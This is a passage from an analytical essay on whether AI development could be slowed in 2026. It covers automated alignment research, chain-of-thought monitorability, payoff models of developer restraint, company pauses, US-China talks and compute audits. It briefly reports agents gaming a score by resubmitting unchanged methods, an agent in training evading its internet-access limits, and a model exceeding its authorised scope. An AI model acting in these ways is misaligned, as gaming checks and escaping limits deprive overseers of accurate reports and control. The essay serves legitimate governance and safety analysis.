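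For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. This supports Belrose's point that researchers can test whether good behaviour extends to new situations, though the new situations were still tests of known faults. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

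Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

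In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So a weaker model can do some of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least for faults people can already measure.

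Opponents of a slowdown can point out that this research required a stronger model than any available in 2023, and that better models will probably find better methods. If so, slowing AI capabilities would also slow safety research.

Someone who wants to slow down can reply that the agents already exist and could keep working on safety while companies stopped training stronger systems. On this argument, a month of delay would yield much more safety research now than it would have in 2023.

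The study's limits are also a reason to allow more time. Its five agents could make 150 attempts in two days, about 30 each, because each test was quick. If a fault appeared only after a week of continuous work, 30 attempts in a row would take about seven months. More computing power would allow more attempts at once, but an attempt that builds on the last result can't start until that result is in. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

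Automated research also requires agents that don't cheat. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, most often by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. More capable agents might, and people would need time to check their work.

The two readings differ on whether better AI speeds up safety research more than capability research. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring but doubts this will be fast enough to match the full potential acceleration in initial training, according to Free Press Journal. If he is right, safety research could fall further behind capability research even as it speeds up each year.

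### Measuring whether safety is catching up

Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of a model's chain of thought. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, a company could declare the milestone met whenever it wanted to continue.

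Capability is also hard to measure because perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after initial training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on OpenAI's graph, though they were released almost three years apart.

One possible measure of safety is monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* treats as a property of both the monitor and the system it watches. It can rise with a better monitor or fall if the model's reasoning is harder to follow. To measure it, testers could set up situations in which a model is likely to misbehave and record what share of the misbehaviour the monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms.

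As companies run more AI agents, monitors would have to catch a larger share of harmful actions to keep the total harm from rising. Suppose agents take a million harmful actions a year and a monitor catches 99% of them, missing 10,000. If companies then run ten times as many agents with the same faults, the monitor has to catch 99.9% to keep the number of misses at 10,000. More capable agents could also do more damage with each missed action, so the share caught would have to rise further.

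Another useful measure is how long serious misbehaviour goes unnoticed, compared with the time between new models. If developers usually find a fault within a week and new models arrive every two months, they have a good chance of fixing it before it spreads. OpenAI's two months would be too long at the rate Anthropic is now training models. Outside investigators would have to check the figure, because a company can't report faults it hasn't found and may prefer not to report others.

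Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict which new faults the next generation of models will have, using only information from earlier generations. Researchers could publish these predictions before a company trains a model, and independent testers could then look for the predicted faults and any others. Repeated successful predictions would be strong evidence that researchers' understanding was keeping up with the models' capabilities. If each new model had serious faults that nobody had predicted, better scores on tests for known faults would provide little reassurance.

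## Whether a slowdown could hold

Whether a slowdown could hold depends on what developers expect of one another and what happens to one that cheats.

### Why both developers press on

Suppose two developers, A and B, are in a prisoner's dilemma where each can hold back or press on. Each cell of the table shows A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
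| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers, A and B, would each get a payoff of 3 if both held back and 1 if both raced, so both prefer joint restraint. But A gets more by pressing on whatever B does (4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B presses on). B faces the same choice, so both press on and end up with 1. Proof that B has stopped wouldn't give A a reason to stop, because A would still gain by continuing.

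A penalty can change this. Pressing on gains a developer one extra point whatever the other developer does. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* and the penalty is *F* points, cheating leaves a developer worse off when *qF* is more than 1. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 2 points, and with a 10% chance it has to exceed 10. Someone also has to be trusted to impose the penalty. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan gives officials a kill switch but includes nothing on how to control those officials.

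Repeated dealings can replace a formal penalty. Suppose the developers receive these payoffs every month, and each holds back until it catches the other cheating, after which both race for good. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's, and *k* the number of months it takes to notice cheating. A cheat gets 4 a month for *k* months and 1 a month afterwards, so holding back is at least as good when

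$$3 \ge 4(1-\delta^k)+\delta^k, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta^k \ge \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the agreement survives as long as cheating is caught within about ten months, but at 0.8 the limit is just under five. δ is much lower for a developer that expects to be so far ahead within months that its rivals could no longer punish it. Recursive self-improvement is therefore harder to restrain by agreement than ordinary competition, at least among people who expect it to produce a decisive lead.

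Fear of a shared disaster changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose that if either developer presses on, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 20 points. Every outcome except joint restraint is then worth 2 points less on average:

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A presses on** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each developer now does best by making the same choice as the other. A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold back, and verification could be enough to persuade A of that. Favaro and Clark's conditional promise fits this kind of game.

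Each developer acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. With these numbers, slowing down can make sense only for a developer that puts the chance of disaster above 5%. One that puts it at 1% will press on anyway, and a worried rival that knows this should press on too. A single company that thinks the risk is low can therefore break up an agreement among worried ones unless it faces a penalty.

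### The restraint of 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

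In the first table, a developer that keeps an unconditional promise gets 0 whenever its rival keeps going, so the change is easy to understand. But the change means Anthropic's commitment lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents. On August 18, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI was slowing both development and release because of concerns about security and alignment. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers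 could secure its systems.

On September 20, an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

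On November 30, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. The delay was not a response to any particular incident. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls the company's 14-day wait for new frontier models an experiment.

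Neither company stopped releasing models that autumn:

| Company | What it held back | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning in August; training and evaluation of its most capable models in September; GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra (from September 3); GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (by November 19) |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model until at least January 2027; use of new frontier models in capability research for 14 days | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22); Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 9) |

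Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so after its pauses OpenAI was still level with Anthropic on that measure.

These delays show that a leading company can hold back alone for several weeks. They are weak evidence on whether a joint slowdown could hold, because nobody attempted one. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training over the summer, but each was dealing with its own incidents, and neither made its pause depend on the other's.

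Outsiders also can't confirm Anthropic's delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for training or will see the actual one. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the author accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

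Altman says slowing down put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but the size of that disadvantage is unclear. The company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *OpenAI* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. But the article attributes this to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2 and competition from Anthropic, and doesn't mention the pauses.

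Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced a six-week delay in training its latest model, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it's hard to know what investors thought of the delay, but they didn't treat it as a disaster. They might react worse to a longer one, because leads among American companies are so short. If Anthropic were three months ahead, even six weeks would use up half its lead.

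The companies do have one joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as industry self-regulation with four layers of oversight, and says Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. The accord may get the companies used to outside scrutiny, but it adds no fine that would change their payoffs.

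### Spending the lead over China

In November, Amodei said the American lead was rarely more than six to 12 months. If American companies stopped while Chinese companies carried on as before, a lead of that size would last six to 12 months. If American companies slowed to half speed, it would last 12 to 24 months, and at three-quarters speed, two to four years. The lead would last longer if Chinese companies progress partly by learning from American models, because a slowdown would leave them less to learn from.

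In a February 2025 interview reported in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei proposed using export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and devoting part of that time to safeguards. If the two countries were level, he said, nothing would stop either from pushing the technology forward. He thought only a convincing case that AI endangered human civilisation could persuade both to stop, and that the arguments at the time were not strong enough.

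America's lead over China may be larger in chips than in models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An administration with this view is unlikely to risk that lead by slowing down.

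On November 16, the administration tried to protect the lead by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Chip controls could give American companies more time to slow down, but they also antagonise China, whose cooperation a longer slowdown would need.

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reported that at their Washington summit in September, they agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. It said the next round of talks would be in November.

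According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

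Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident channel, a more cautious description than Bessent's. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Also on November 19, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

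In early December, the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The Chinese experts who rejected a general slowdown at the Hong Kong forum still saw room for cooperation on safety. Gong Ke suggested that the two countries start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

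None of these agreements limits the pace of AI. An incident channel could help a later slowdown, because officials who have exchanged accurate warnings have some reason to believe each other. But the two governments haven't yet shown that they can run even an incident channel, which is much simpler than a slowdown.

### What inspectors would see

One expert thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Inspectors can count missiles, but counting chips is only the start of verifying an AI agreement, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

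| What to observe | How inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales records and regular counts | Smuggled chips, or chips that one company rents to another |
| Data centres | Power use, satellite images and visits | Small sites, or large ones spread over several buildings |
| Training runs | Records of what the chips are doing, checked by auditors on site | Training disguised as other work, and better methods that need fewer chips |

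Large data centres are the easiest to find because they use so much electricity. An agreement on pace depends most on identifying training runs, which are the hardest to detect. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model and scoring the results, so from outside it can look like running a model for customers. A company could also use an existing model to search for better training methods, which might leave no large run for inspectors to find.

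*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published through Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, proposes a way to check what chips are used for. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would then shift computing power from capability research to serving customers and safety work. In one illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

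Capping the share of computing power spent on capability research has an advantage over leaving chips idle, since companies could still earn money by serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces the computing power for research by a factor of about 4.3. If a company's total computing power grows fivefold a year, the amount for research would return to its earlier level in about 11 months.

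Larsen and Dean think a year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to build a more durable system. The cap would also give companies a reason to label capability research as something else. An auditor could confirm that a chip was training a model but still be unsure whether the purpose was safety. But even imperfect audits would be better than the current situation, in which outsiders can rely only on what Anthropic tells them about when it starts training.

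A limit on capability would not require watching every chip, but developers would have to measure capability in the same way. Pachocki proposes using perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that perplexity is hard to compare between developers. Models predict text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

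Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a certain word, each with a total log-perplexity of 1.4. If one model treats the word as a single token and the other splits it into two, the first scores 1.4 per token and the second 0.7. The second would seem much closer to a limit, although neither is better. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion. Developers would still have to test on the same text and make sure that nobody had trained on it. A company could also submit a deliberately weakened model to stay under the limit, so an auditor would need access to the real one.

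### Treaties and pledges

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report on a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey about AI governance in 2035. More than 80% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expect governance to be fragmented, and only 5% think domestic institutions such as regulators and courts will keep up with AI. The experts consider an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules. More than 70% say a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change.

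In the survey, 54% of respondents expect dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop frontier AI by 2035, while 46% expect only a few. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them would keep to it would be 81% with two developers and about 8% with 24. If the 54% are right, a slowdown would be easier to arrange now than in 2035. The survey was about governance in general, so it doesn't show how many experts think a slowdown is possible.

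The experts' view of accidents is plausible, but the break-in at Hugging Face led mostly to voluntary measures. A worse accident might produce binding rules, though governments would then write them in a hurry.

Researchers could also act without waiting for governments or their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier laboratory sign. The proposal lists seven laboratories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each laboratory, with the laboratories' names hidden, and would publish signatories' names only if every laboratory reached *N*.

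The condition addresses the fear of stopping alone, the main obstacle in the second payoff table. Signers would give up little unless enough others joined, and the count would show how many people were prepared to make a sacrifice. That would be better evidence than a petition that requires nothing of its signers. But the laboratory with the fewest willing researchers could block the whole plan. The proposal admits that Chinese researchers might face consequences beyond losing their jobs. Foreign researchers in the United States could lose their visas unless they found a new sponsor within 60 days of being dismissed. The website would also have to confirm where people worked without alerting their employers, a problem the proposal doesn't really solve.

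A commenter doubted that a walkout would slow progress much if progress depends more on computing power than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that laboratories still need their researchers, but conceded that the researchers' chance to have a major impact may be ending. As Claude leads more of Anthropic's research, a strike by the company's staff would achieve less. The same commenter estimated that the companies they trusted least, including Meta and xAI, were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would fail unless xAI's staff joined. Amodei's estimate of China's lag is longer, which suggests that American rivals could undermine a slowdown by the leading companies before Chinese ones did.

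### What should change minds

A joint delay that succeeded under inspection would be some evidence that a slowdown could hold. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each put off a training run by three months, with auditors checking that none of them used its chips for a secret run. If all three waited and no other company overtook them, it would be hard to argue that competition makes restraint impossible. The result would be much more persuasive if a Chinese company also took part. Even then, it would be weak evidence about a delay of several years, which would increase the reward for cheating and give outsiders longer to catch up.

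Supporters of a slowdown should become less confident if a rival races ahead during one, but their response should depend on how it happens. If a participant secretly trains a stronger model and auditors miss it, verification has failed. If a participant leaves openly and suffers no serious consequences, the penalties were too weak. If a company that never joined takes the lead, the agreement had too few members. If auditors caught a cheating participant within weeks, before it gained much, that would be mildly encouraging.

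Companies often finish training a model well before they release it, so a new release during the delay would not by itself prove that anyone had cheated. To tell whether a model was trained before the delay or in violation of it, outsiders would need to know when each training run began and ended.
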